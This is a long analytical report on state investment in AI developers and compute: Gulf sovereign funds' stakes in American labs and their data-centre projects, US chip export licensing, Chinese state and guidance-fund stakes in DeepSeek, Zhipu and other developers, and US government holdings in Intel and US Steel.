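HUMAIN's shares in xAI cost far less than the data centres will. At S&P's estimate of $13 million per megawatt for Saudi Arabia, 3 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $39 billion, probably excluding chips. HUMAIN has started to spread that cost. On 1 November the state oil company Saudi Aramco acquired 49% of HUMAIN, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%. The kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund has also agreed to provide up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. That would pay for about 25 megawatts of chips and grid connections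 that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

### Campus AI in France

MGX's venture with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia puts Emirati money into a data centre in France, which the UAE can't use to build an industry at home. French and Emirati leaders announced the project around an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The campus, in the village of Fouju, should cost €50 billion, according to TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. Mistral would have priority access to the computing power, according to Varghese.

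The local prefect approved the project on 29 July 2026. According to Lautier's *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne*, the plan is for 11 data centres with about 1.4 gigawatts on 90 hectares of farmland, and a petition against it has 50,000 signatures. To reach their target of up to 3 gigawatts, the partners would need other sites or a larger one. Because approval came only in July, the campus could hardly have been running by November.

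*Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre. The company already runs a 40-megawatt hall near Paris and is building another site in Sweden, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*.

Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral, but MGX has not announced any. So Abu Dhabi could become an important supplier to Mistral without owning part of it. Abu Dhabi may expect to earn rent from the campus. It would also gain an ally in the French government and a working relationship with an AI company outside the United States, which could be useful if relations with Washington became difficult.

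### Qatar and Qai

Qatar set up a national AI company later than its neighbours did. QIA had already invested in xAI and Anthropic when it created the state-owned Qai in December 2025. Qai and the Canadian investment manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion partnership to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

On 23 November 2026 the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* that up to 200,000 will go to data centres that American companies own there, and the rest to Qai. The US Commerce Department valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars.

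HUMAIN's plan gives a rough idea of how much power these chips would need. Its first 6,000 chips use 14 megawatts and the next 21,000 use 70, or 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, Qatar's 300,000 chips would need 700 to 1,000 megawatts, and Qai's portion about 230 to 330.

Qatar is still at an early stage of building AI computing capacity. Qai was installing chips with the local data-centre operator MEEZA in October, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026), but the companies' operating AI capacity is not public. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* reported that one recent MEEZA contract covered 3.6 megawatts. Qai is also expanding abroad through a large data-centre project in the United Kingdom, according to The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through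 major UK data centre project* (2026).

**The four projects in late November 2026**

| Project | Announced money | Planned capacity | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | $30 billion for the first gigawatt | 1 GW, within a 5 GW plan now under revision | None confirmed; first 200 MW reportedly almost finished |
| HUMAIN and xAI | $3 billion for xAI shares; cost of the site undisclosed | 500 MW | None announced |
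| Campus AI | €50 billion | 1.4 GW at Fouju; up to 3 GW in total | None; approved in July 2026 |
| Qai and partners | $20 billion with Brookfield; chips worth tens of billions | Chips for roughly 0.7 to 1 GW, including American-owned sites | Undisclosed |

If these states bought shares to get data centres, most have so far received only promises. The shares have done better, at least for MGX, which had a large paper gain on Anthropic before anyone confirmed that Stargate UAE was working.

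### How chip licences give Washington leverage

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. A company that wants to sell them to a restricted country applies for a licence, usually for a particular buyer and product. The bureau can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it later.

The United States blocked most large chip sales to the Gulf until 2025 because officials feared the chips would reach China. That year it allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At HUMAIN's rate of power use, 35,000 chips would need roughly 80 to 120 megawatts, about half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. G42 and its American partners would therefore need US approval to buy more chips for the site.

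In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that qualify for more exemptions from export licensing. Exporters still need a licence to send the most advanced chips to most Emirati buyers, but G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and several American companies with sites in the UAE can now receive them without one.

Even for approved companies, everyone who will use the chips must be on the approved list, and the usual bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. MGX is not on the list, but the bureau promised to review licence applications involving it favourably.

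G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they become "U.S. companies" or the bureau renews its approval. The rule does not define "U.S. companies". Export-control specialists had never seen anything like it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American owner. It has reportedly held exploratory talks about such a sale.

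A sale would be a strange result for Abu Dhabi, which has spent years building G42 into a national champion and wanted chips partly to have an AI industry of its own. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, said she expects Abu Dhabi to try to renew the approval instead. She thinks Washington will leave the wording vague as long as the trade is profitable and no security problem appears.

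The deadline gives Washington leverage even if it never forces a sale. By April, G42 and its partners will have spent billions of dollars on buildings and power that are worth much less without chips. Data centres also need new chips every few years to stay competitive, so each generation gives Washington another chance to ask for concessions. The United States has less control over chips already installed, although it could stop further deliveries.

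A cut-off would also hurt American companies. Nvidia would lose sales, and OpenAI and Oracle would lose a site they have helped plan. A complete ban is therefore a less believable threat than a delay or a demand that G42 drop a particular customer.

Chip licences also affect how Gulf funds are likely to use their shares, because the funds probably have more to fear from the US government than AI companies have to fear from them. Suppose MGX wanted OpenAI to supply a customer that the US government distrusted. OpenAI could refuse, and the request might endanger G42's access to chips. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, would have to weigh the benefit of supplying that customer against the risk to G42.

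### Did the shares buy better access?

The best evidence that the shares helped Gulf states get chips is the difference in how the US treats those states. The UAE has shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and has the most favourable legal status. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has a small stake in one of the three, and the kingdom relies on a licence that Washington can revoke. The bureau also named MGX specifically, which is hard to explain if its investments in American AI didn't matter.

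But the two countries also differ in other ways. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status it shares only with India. An American export-control officer works in the country with local authorities to stop smuggling, and Park says it isn't clear that HUMAIN has a similar arrangement. Officials worried about China would care about both differences, no matter who owned OpenAI.

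The bureau justified the July rule by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help in the war, its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati foreign direct investment, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the rule mainly as a reward for military help. A stake of about 1% doesn't usually count as direct investment, which is normally defined as at least 10% of the votes. But officials may use the term loosely, and the UAE can include AI shares in the $1.4 trillion it has promised to invest in the United States.

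Money that went to the president's family is another possible explanation for MGX's good treatment. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million transaction. MGX used the venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democratic lawmakers have asked whether such deals influenced chip approvals, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. Nobody has shown publicly that they did, but the deals make it harder to attribute MGX's treatment to its OpenAI shares.

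Countries with no known state shareholding in the American developers have also obtained chips and data centres.

| Country | State-backed stake in an American developer | Chips or status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Up to 35,000 chips approved in 2025; licence-free access for selected companies since July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI | Up to 35,000 chips approved in 2025 |
| Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | 300,000 chips approved in November 2026 |
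| Israel | None announced | More than 200,000 chips planned by 2030 |
| Norway | None in OpenAI | Stargate site announced in 2025, with a target of 100,000 chips |
| China | None confirmed | 879,000 older chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026 |

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest, didn't take part in OpenAI's funding rounds, but OpenAI still chose Norway in July 2025 for a planned 230-megawatt site powered by hydroelectricity. In September 2025 it also announced a smaller Stargate project in the United Kingdom. These were only plans, but they suggest that OpenAI didn't require a host government to buy its shares.

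However, Norway, the United Kingdom and Israel were already close American allies, and Washington had fewer doubts about selling to them. The Gulf states had to overcome Washington's suspicions about China, so they may have needed to offer more. The ideal comparison would be a Gulf monarchy with the same energy, wealth and American bases but no AI shares, though no close match exists.

Chip approvals for China show how much access depends on American policy at the time. The United States licensed nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. That is about 25 times the number it had approved for G42, even though China is a rival and has no confirmed state stake in any American developer. The chips licensed for China were of an older type than the GB300, and it is unclear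 how many Nvidia and AMD shipped. Still, it is difficult to argue from these figures that shareholding is the usual way to get chips.

The order of events in Saudi Arabia supports the same conclusion, because HUMAIN received approval for 35,000 chips in 2025, before it bought into xAI. Qatar received its much larger approval after QIA had invested, but this was nearly two years after QIA joined an xAI funding round in December 2024, and Washington was by then approving sales more freely across the region. Amazon and Apple were also among the companies that got licence-free access in the UAE, so companies did not need MGX as a major backer to get it.

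The shares may have helped the Gulf states get chips, as part of a larger package of investment, military cooperation and distance from China. No public evidence shows that these states would have received fewer chips without the shares.

### Do the deals tie the Gulf to the United States?

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf will buy AI from someone, so the United States is better off if the chips, cloud software and models are American. Once a country's data centres run on Nvidia chips and its ministries use OpenAI's models, changing suppliers is expensive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. He expects the relationship to survive a change of party control in Congress.

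G42's break with Huawei and the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China both support this argument. Washington got these concessions by controlling something the Gulf wanted. If it had refused to sell at all, G42 would have had less reason to give up its Chinese suppliers. Gulf investment in American AI companies may add to the effect, since Abu Dhabi now loses money if those companies do badly.

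But the UAE's promises about AI don't cover everything Abu Dhabi owns, and two of its other state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei has run a cloud business since September 2023. A Gulf state could therefore use American technology in its most advanced data centres while keeping Chinese partners elsewhere, and decide later how much to rely on each.

Critics also worry that Chinese companies could use chips in Abu Dhabi by renting them over the internet, without having to smuggle them out. The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The rules should reduce the risk, but they rely on data-centre operators knowing who their customers really are.

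Running a model in the Gulf normally means keeping a copy of its weights there. Thieves could copy the weights, and a host government could in principle seize the machines during a dispute. Seizure would probably end the country's supply of American chips, so it would make sense only in an extreme crisis. Theft is more worrying because a thief might never be caught. Iran's attacks have added the risk of physical damage, which was less prominent when Gulf states negotiated these deals. In September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept solely in one of its damaged Emirati zones.

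Soliman thinks the Gulf's dependence on the United States may decrease. He expects cheap energy, capital and open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to give the region an autonomy that no single foreign power can fully control. Lock-in and autonomy can coexist for a while, because a country that relies on American chips today can use the income and experience to rely on them less later.

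Gulf governments have a recent reason to want more than shares. When a US order led Anthropic to disable its strongest models in June 2026, customers in Qatar and the UAE lost access too, even though those countries' funds, QIA and MGX, owned shares in the company. Bruno Retailleau, a French politician, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could find itself disconnected overnight. MGX's partnership with Mistral offers Abu Dhabi a supplier only partly outside American control, because Mistral's data centres also run on Nvidia chips.

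## Chinese state money in AI developers

Chinese governments mostly invest in AI developers on their own territory, which they can also license and inspect, whereas Gulf and Singaporean funds bought small stakes in American companies that their own governments don't regulate. By early December 2026, state-backed investors had invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Zhipu and, reportedly, MiniMax, which are five of China's best-known independent AI developers. These investors range from a national AI fund to the investment companies of single city districts, and their aims differ.

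### How a guidance fund works

A government finance department usually starts a guidance fund with public money, then seeks more from others, such as state-owned companies, banks, insurers and private investors. Many guidance funds invest in smaller sub-funds, whose managers choose the companies, much as MGX does for its outside investors. A sub-fund's manager typically earns about 2% of the fund each year in fees, plus 20% of the profits.

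In the sub-fund's contract, the government names the industries it wants to grow and often requires a minimum investment in local companies, set as a multiple of its own contribution. If a city puts 300 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion yuan and the multiple is 1.5, the manager must invest at least 450 million yuan in the city and can invest the other 550 million anywhere. If the city has few good AI companies, the manager can ask one from Beijing to open a subsidiary there, which many cities count toward the minimum.

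A sub-fund has a fixed life, often seven to ten years, so the manager has to plan how to sell its shares. The manager can sell them on the stock market after a company lists, sell them to another investor, or make the company or its founder buy them back. Buy-back clauses, which are common in China, make an investment in a struggling company work more like a loan and give founders a reason to list by the agreed date.

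Listing is usually the most profitable way for investors to cash out, but the company needs regulators' approval. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange made listing easier by clarifying how "high-quality" AI companies could go public before they had much revenue, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026). The Chinese state can therefore improve the prospects of its own investments by changing the listing rules, which no Gulf fund can do for its shares in OpenAI.

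Headline figures for guidance funds tend to overstate how much money the funds have. Zero2IPO, a Chinese firm that tracks private investment, counted about 2,100 of them by the end of 2023. Their combined target was roughly 12 trillion yuan, of which investors had committed about 7 trillion.

### Central and local aims

The central government wants China to have strong AI companies and to depend less on foreign chips. It has little reason to care whether a company is in Hangzhou or Chengdu, but city leaders care a great deal, because the company's jobs, taxes and prestige go to the city it chooses. Provincial governments may be happy for a company to move between their cities but not to leave the province.

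These aims conflict when cities use their funds to lure companies from one another, or when each city builds its own version of the same industry. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told governments not to set up funds to attract companies. It encouraged them to reduce or drop local investment targets, and to judge a fund on its whole portfolio instead of punishing managers for each loss. City officials still have the same reasons to want companies, so the new rules may change the funds' contracts more than how officials behave.

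National funds have fewer local obligations. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025 with $8.8 billion, can back a developer in any city. One of its founding investors was the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund III", which the central government created to make China more self-sufficient in chips.

Local state money also exposes a company to local politics. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, halted its plan to list in Hong Kong shortly after China's anti-corruption watchdog announced on 24 November 2026 that it was investigating the city's Communist Party chief, Chen Jining. Chen had made AI central to Shanghai's economic strategy, and nearly every AI company in the city had sought his support, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The securities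 regulator is reviewing technology investments linked to him, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Reuters did not establish wrongdoing by the companies, and some listing delays may ease once Chen has a successor.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised money from several local governments in less than a year. In December 2024, it raised 3 billion yuan from investors including the state-backed Zhongguancun Science City in Beijing, where Zhipu is based. In March 2025, Hangzhou City Investment Group's industrial fund and Shangcheng Capital joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan. State-backed investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu added roughly 800 million yuan that month. Two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, invested a combined 1 billion yuan in July, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI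 raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025).

The Hangzhou investment seems to have come with a local aim. Zhipu said it would use the money to improve its models and to serve businesses in Zhejiang (Hangzhou's province) and the wider Yangtze delta, according to HotNews' *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Zhipu might want customers in such a rich region anyway, but it would have had less reason to single out the region in a funding announcement if the money had come from elsewhere.

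Local government funds may also have helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned companies. The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* credits them with this but gives no example, so the claim is plausible but poorly documented.

Zhipu also had fewer alternatives than before. In January 2025 the United States put it on a trade blacklist, and new American rules restricted investment in Chinese AI developers. Some of Zhipu's state money came from Saudi Arabia, though. Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco venture fund, had invested in 2024.

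Zhipu was worth about 24.4 billion yuan before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If the two Shanghai investors paid their full 1 billion yuan at that valuation, they bought about 4% of the company. By May, Zhipu's shares were worth HK$424.6 billion, so the Shanghai stake would have been worth roughly $2 billion, about 14 times what it cost. The investors couldn't sell yet, because Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling pre-listing shares for one year after the listing.

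Zhipu has one class of shares, so a state fund with 4% of the company has 4% of the votes. Any extra rights the funds had negotiated, such as vetoes or buy-backs, should have ended when Zhipu listed, because Hong Kong's exchange generally requires this so that all shareholders are treated equally.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong the same month but gives investors much less say. Its two founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each on most matters, while other shares carry one. Yan Junjie, one of the founders, was to control 74.1 million Class B shares and 5 million Class A shares after the listing, according to MiniMax's draft prospectus. Investors from the earlier funding rounds owned about 62% of the company before the listing, but the ten-to-one rule left them with about 17% of the votes on most matters. On a few decisions, such as changing the company's constitution, every share carries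 one vote.

Chinese press reports from 2025 list Shanghai state capital among the investors in MiniMax's last private round but do not give the amount. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund backed the company's listing, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). The emirate also has money in MiniMax's American competitors, through different funds.

### StepFun and Moonshot

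StepFun depends more openly on local government. Its investors include investment vehicles of the Shanghai municipal and district governments, alongside the internet company Tencent and the venture firm Qiming, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). The Hong Kong government's investment company has also been listed as a shareholder, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* (2026).

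The state money seems to have affected StepFun's corporate structure. Like many Chinese start-ups, StepFun had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier to raise foreign money and list abroad. In 2026 it moved the parent company to China. Two people who knew about the decision told Reuters that StepFun thought a Chinese structure more appropriate for a company with so much state capital. But the securities regulator had just told some companies with offshore parents to do the same, so StepFun might have moved anyway. Moonshot, which had less state money, was considering the same move that spring.

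Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised about $2 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the venture arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company. An investment firm of the state-owned phone company China Mobile also took part, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation* (2026). iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026) traces that information to a post by Huafeng Capital, not to Moonshot.

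In July Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, and the national AI fund was reportedly one of the main investors, according to 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*. Investors in the round bought 10% of the company in total, so the fund bought less than that. The fund's terms are not public. Moonshot originally hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion, which suggests it had plenty of willing investors and could have done without the fund.

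### DeepSeek

DeepSeek relied for years on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It turned to outside investors in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). DeepSeek didn't announce the round, and some of the best public evidence of its price came from a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. The company reported that a fund in which it had invested had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan.

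DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly provided about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised in the company's funding round, which closed in June. Leading the round helped him keep control of the company, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Early reports had suggested that the state would have a large role. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) described the national AI fund as the lead investor, with Big Fund III also involved.

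Liang also set unusual terms. Most investors put their money into a partnership that he managed, got no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, with votes and without the five-year restriction, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Reuters could not verify the report behind these details. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a November account of DeepSeek's second round, also describes national-level funds as the exception to the rule against votes.

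DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round, twice as much as in the first, which brought its valuation to 615.5 billion yuan. State-backed investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, which relays The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan, and China Telecom and the insurer China Life also took part.

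State-backed investors put about 29.5 billion yuan into the two rounds and own roughly 5% of DeepSeek. Nearly all of the money came in the second round, in which most outside investors again got no votes. If the 2% of state money in the first round included the national AI fund, the fund paid at most about 1 billion yuan for a stake that is now around 0.25%. The fund may have bought more since. The company register implies that about 1 billion yuan of the second round went into DeepSeek directly instead of through Liang's partnership, which would fit another purchase by the fund. Even with that purchase, the fund would own less than 0.5% of DeepSeek.

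The fund can't outvote Liang, but its stake may still give it access to information. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and under Chinese law any shareholder in such a company can read its board resolutions and ask to see its accounting books. The fund probably has these rights because it is a direct shareholder, whereas China Mobile, as a partner in Liang's vehicle, probably does not. The rights would be much weaker if DeepSeek became a joint-stock company in order to list, because normally only shareholders with at least 3% of a joint-stock company can ask to see its books.

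Some state investors stayed out of the second round because of its structure. A manager of public money may find it hard to justify spending billions on shares without votes, particularly when DeepSeek gave investors little information and hardly negotiated. Not every purchase by a state-owned investor is government policy, and some had commercial reasons to accept these terms. CITIC Securities, for example, is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's listing in Shanghai, for which it would earn fees. China Mobile sells cloud computing and could use or host DeepSeek's models.

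**State-backed investors in five Chinese developers, early December 2026**

| Developer | State-backed investors | Size | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Investors from Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai, Zhuhai and Chengdu; a Saudi Aramco fund | About 4% for the two Shanghai investors when they bought | One vote per share |
| MiniMax | Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund; reportedly Shanghai state capital | Undisclosed | One vote per share on most matters, against ten for founders' shares |
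| StepFun | Shanghai municipal and district vehicles; Hong Kong's investment company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Moonshot | National AI fund and a China Mobile firm, both according to reports | Under 10% for the national fund's July purchase | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, China Life and others | About 5% together | Votes for the national fund; none for most others |

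### Special management shares

Chinese state bodies also own tiny stakes in parts of some internet companies, mainly to supervise them. These stakes, called special management shares in China, are a form of golden share. Party leaders proposed them in 2013 for state media organisations that were becoming companies, and officials later extended them to private internet platforms.

In April 2021, a state-owned company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It paid about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000), a small sum given that ByteDance was one of the world's most valuable start-ups. The buyer's owners included the China Internet Investment Fund, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, helped set up. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao.

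The state shareholder appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to press accounts, the subsidiary's charter also gives the state a say in business strategy and investment, and a role in choosing the person responsible for content. ByteDance has said that the arrangement covers only services in China and does not affect TikTok.

In January 2023, a company linked to the same internet fund bought 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary of Alibaba's media business and appointed a director. The terms are clearer at Weibo, a social network that has to file reports with American regulators. A state investor owns 1% of a Weibo operating company and can appoint one of its three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

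These powers are far greater than those of a Gulf fund with 1% of Anthropic, but they apply only to particular subsidiaries. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in its cloud division, so a director at a media subsidiary in Guangzhou has no vote on when Alibaba releases the next model.

### What the shares add to regulation and the Party

The Chinese state had a great deal of power over these companies before it owned any part of them. Regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. The internet fund made its purchase in Guangzhou almost two years after the fine.

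Since August 2023, public generative AI services in China have had to follow rules that ban content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. DeepSeek had to comply with the rules even when Liang's hedge fund was its only source of funding.

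The Party also has its own channels of influence. Its constitution requires a Party branch in any workplace, including private companies, with three or more Party members, and company law requires companies to support the branch's activities. Senior leaders can invite a founder to a meeting, as the premier did with Liang in January 2025.

DeepSeek's choice of chips shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of influence. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. The state got the company to try Huawei's chips with no known shareholding in it at the time, and a shareholder vote would probably not have solved the technical problems.

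Shares probably help the state most with things that regulators do badly. A state-appointed director can learn about a product while engineers are still designing it, and object before the company has spent much on it. A regulator often hears later and has to issue a formal order. A state shareholder can also offer money, customers and introductions, which makes it easier to get a company to do things that no law requires, such as opening an office in Hangzhou.

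Companies may welcome a state shareholder because officials might be slower to punish a developer if the national AI fund would lose money as a result. State ownership can weaken supervision, because a city that owns part of a company and wants it to go public has a reason to overlook its problems.

### Two studies of government investors

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private venture capital in China, using data on the funds, the companies they backed and those companies' later growth. It reports that government funds invested about $184 billion in more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

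Government funds spread their money across more of the country than private funds did. They also chose companies with weaker records at the time, by measures such as how much software they had produced. These companies then grew faster than those that private funds chose. Private investors often invested in a company after a government fund did, especially when the company had a weak record and the fund was from its home town and had invested directly.

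One explanation is that local officials know things about local companies that investors in Beijing or Shenzhen don't, so their investment is a useful signal. But companies with weak records also have more room to grow. A government that invests in a company can also give it contracts or data, and these might be what drives the growth and attracts private investors. The study was not an experiment, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

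The study shows that government funds direct money to places and companies that private funds would have neglected, which is one national aim. Software output and growth are weak evidence of whether a developer switched to Chinese chips or released a model sooner because a state fund asked, so the study doesn't establish that the funds change what an AI company builds.

In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) tested whether private fund managers want government money. They worked with a company that serves China's private investment industry and surveyed managers and the investors who supply their capital. Together, the respondents managed nearly $1 trillion.

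The researchers showed managers profiles of invented investors and asked them to rate each as a possible partner. They randomly varied the investors' features, including ties to the government. The managers knew the profiles were invented, but they also knew the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real investors, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Because the features were random, a consistent difference in ratings between investors with and without government ties had to come from those ties rather than from, say, government investors being larger.

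On average, private managers liked an investor less if it had government ties. The best-performing managers disliked such investors most, while government-owned managers did not mind them. In follow-up questions, the main reason managers gave was political interference in their decisions. They also saw benefits in political connections, but not enough to outweigh the interference.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than Beraja and colleagues have, but it covers only what managers want when choosing investors for their funds. It doesn't cover how AI developers choose their own shareholders. The managers' fear of interference also doesn't prove that governments interfere often, though people in the industry are in a good position to know.

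If developers feel the same way, governments will have the least influence over the companies they most want to steer. The strongest companies can refuse state money or accept it on their own terms, while weaker ones will accept it with conditions. The 2026 deals fit this pattern so far. DeepSeek, which had more willing investors than it could accept, took nearly 30 billion yuan from state-backed investors and gave almost none of them votes. StepFun relied on Shanghai's funds and had to stop its listing when the city's party chief fell from power.

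## The United States and Europe as shareholders

The US government owns nearly a tenth of Intel, can veto decisions at US Steel, and has shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) in several dozen other companies. By early December 2026 it had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, although President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI itself had suggested some form of public ownership. In Europe, France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, and the United Kingdom has set aside money for domestic AI companies.

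### Intel and US Steel

Intel, the American chipmaker, is by far the largest holding. According to Intel, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion and 9.9% of the company. The government had already promised Intel most of this money as grants. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) divides the $8.9 billion into $5.7 billion of unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence.

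The official aim was to expand chip manufacturing in the United States and give taxpayers a return on their money. Trump was blunter, saying he had told Intel's chief executive, "I can solve your problem, but I want 10% of the company", according to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*. Days before the announcement, Trump had called for the executive to resign over past ties to China.

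The government has very few rights for a shareholder of this size. It has no board seat and no special access to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also has a five-year warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories that the government wants it to keep, but it doesn't give officials a vote on the sale. Intel nevertheless warned investors that such a large government holding could limit future deals that would benefit them, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

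The stake has gained a great deal of value. It was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Even at the peak, the government's gain was about $52 billion, less than the "60 or $70 billion" Trump claimed in July.

The US government demanded a golden share, which lets it block some company decisions, as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for about $14 billion in June 2025. The government put in no money and gets no share of the profits. Its stated aim was to keep steel production and jobs in the United States. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, such shares are rare in America but familiar in Europe, where Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales.

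The share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. US Steel also needs consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories or move production abroad, according to Holland & Knight and Fortune (2025). The consent must come from Trump or someone he chooses while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards, according to S&P Global. Trump chose William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, in a notice in the Federal Register.

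The administration used this power within three months, when it stopped US Steel from shutting down a plant in Granite City, Illinois, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. The share that gave the government this power has no financial value, while its Intel stake, worth tens of billions of dollars, gives it almost no say. An AI developer that offered Washington "a stake" could be offering something like either of these.

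### The rest of the portfolio

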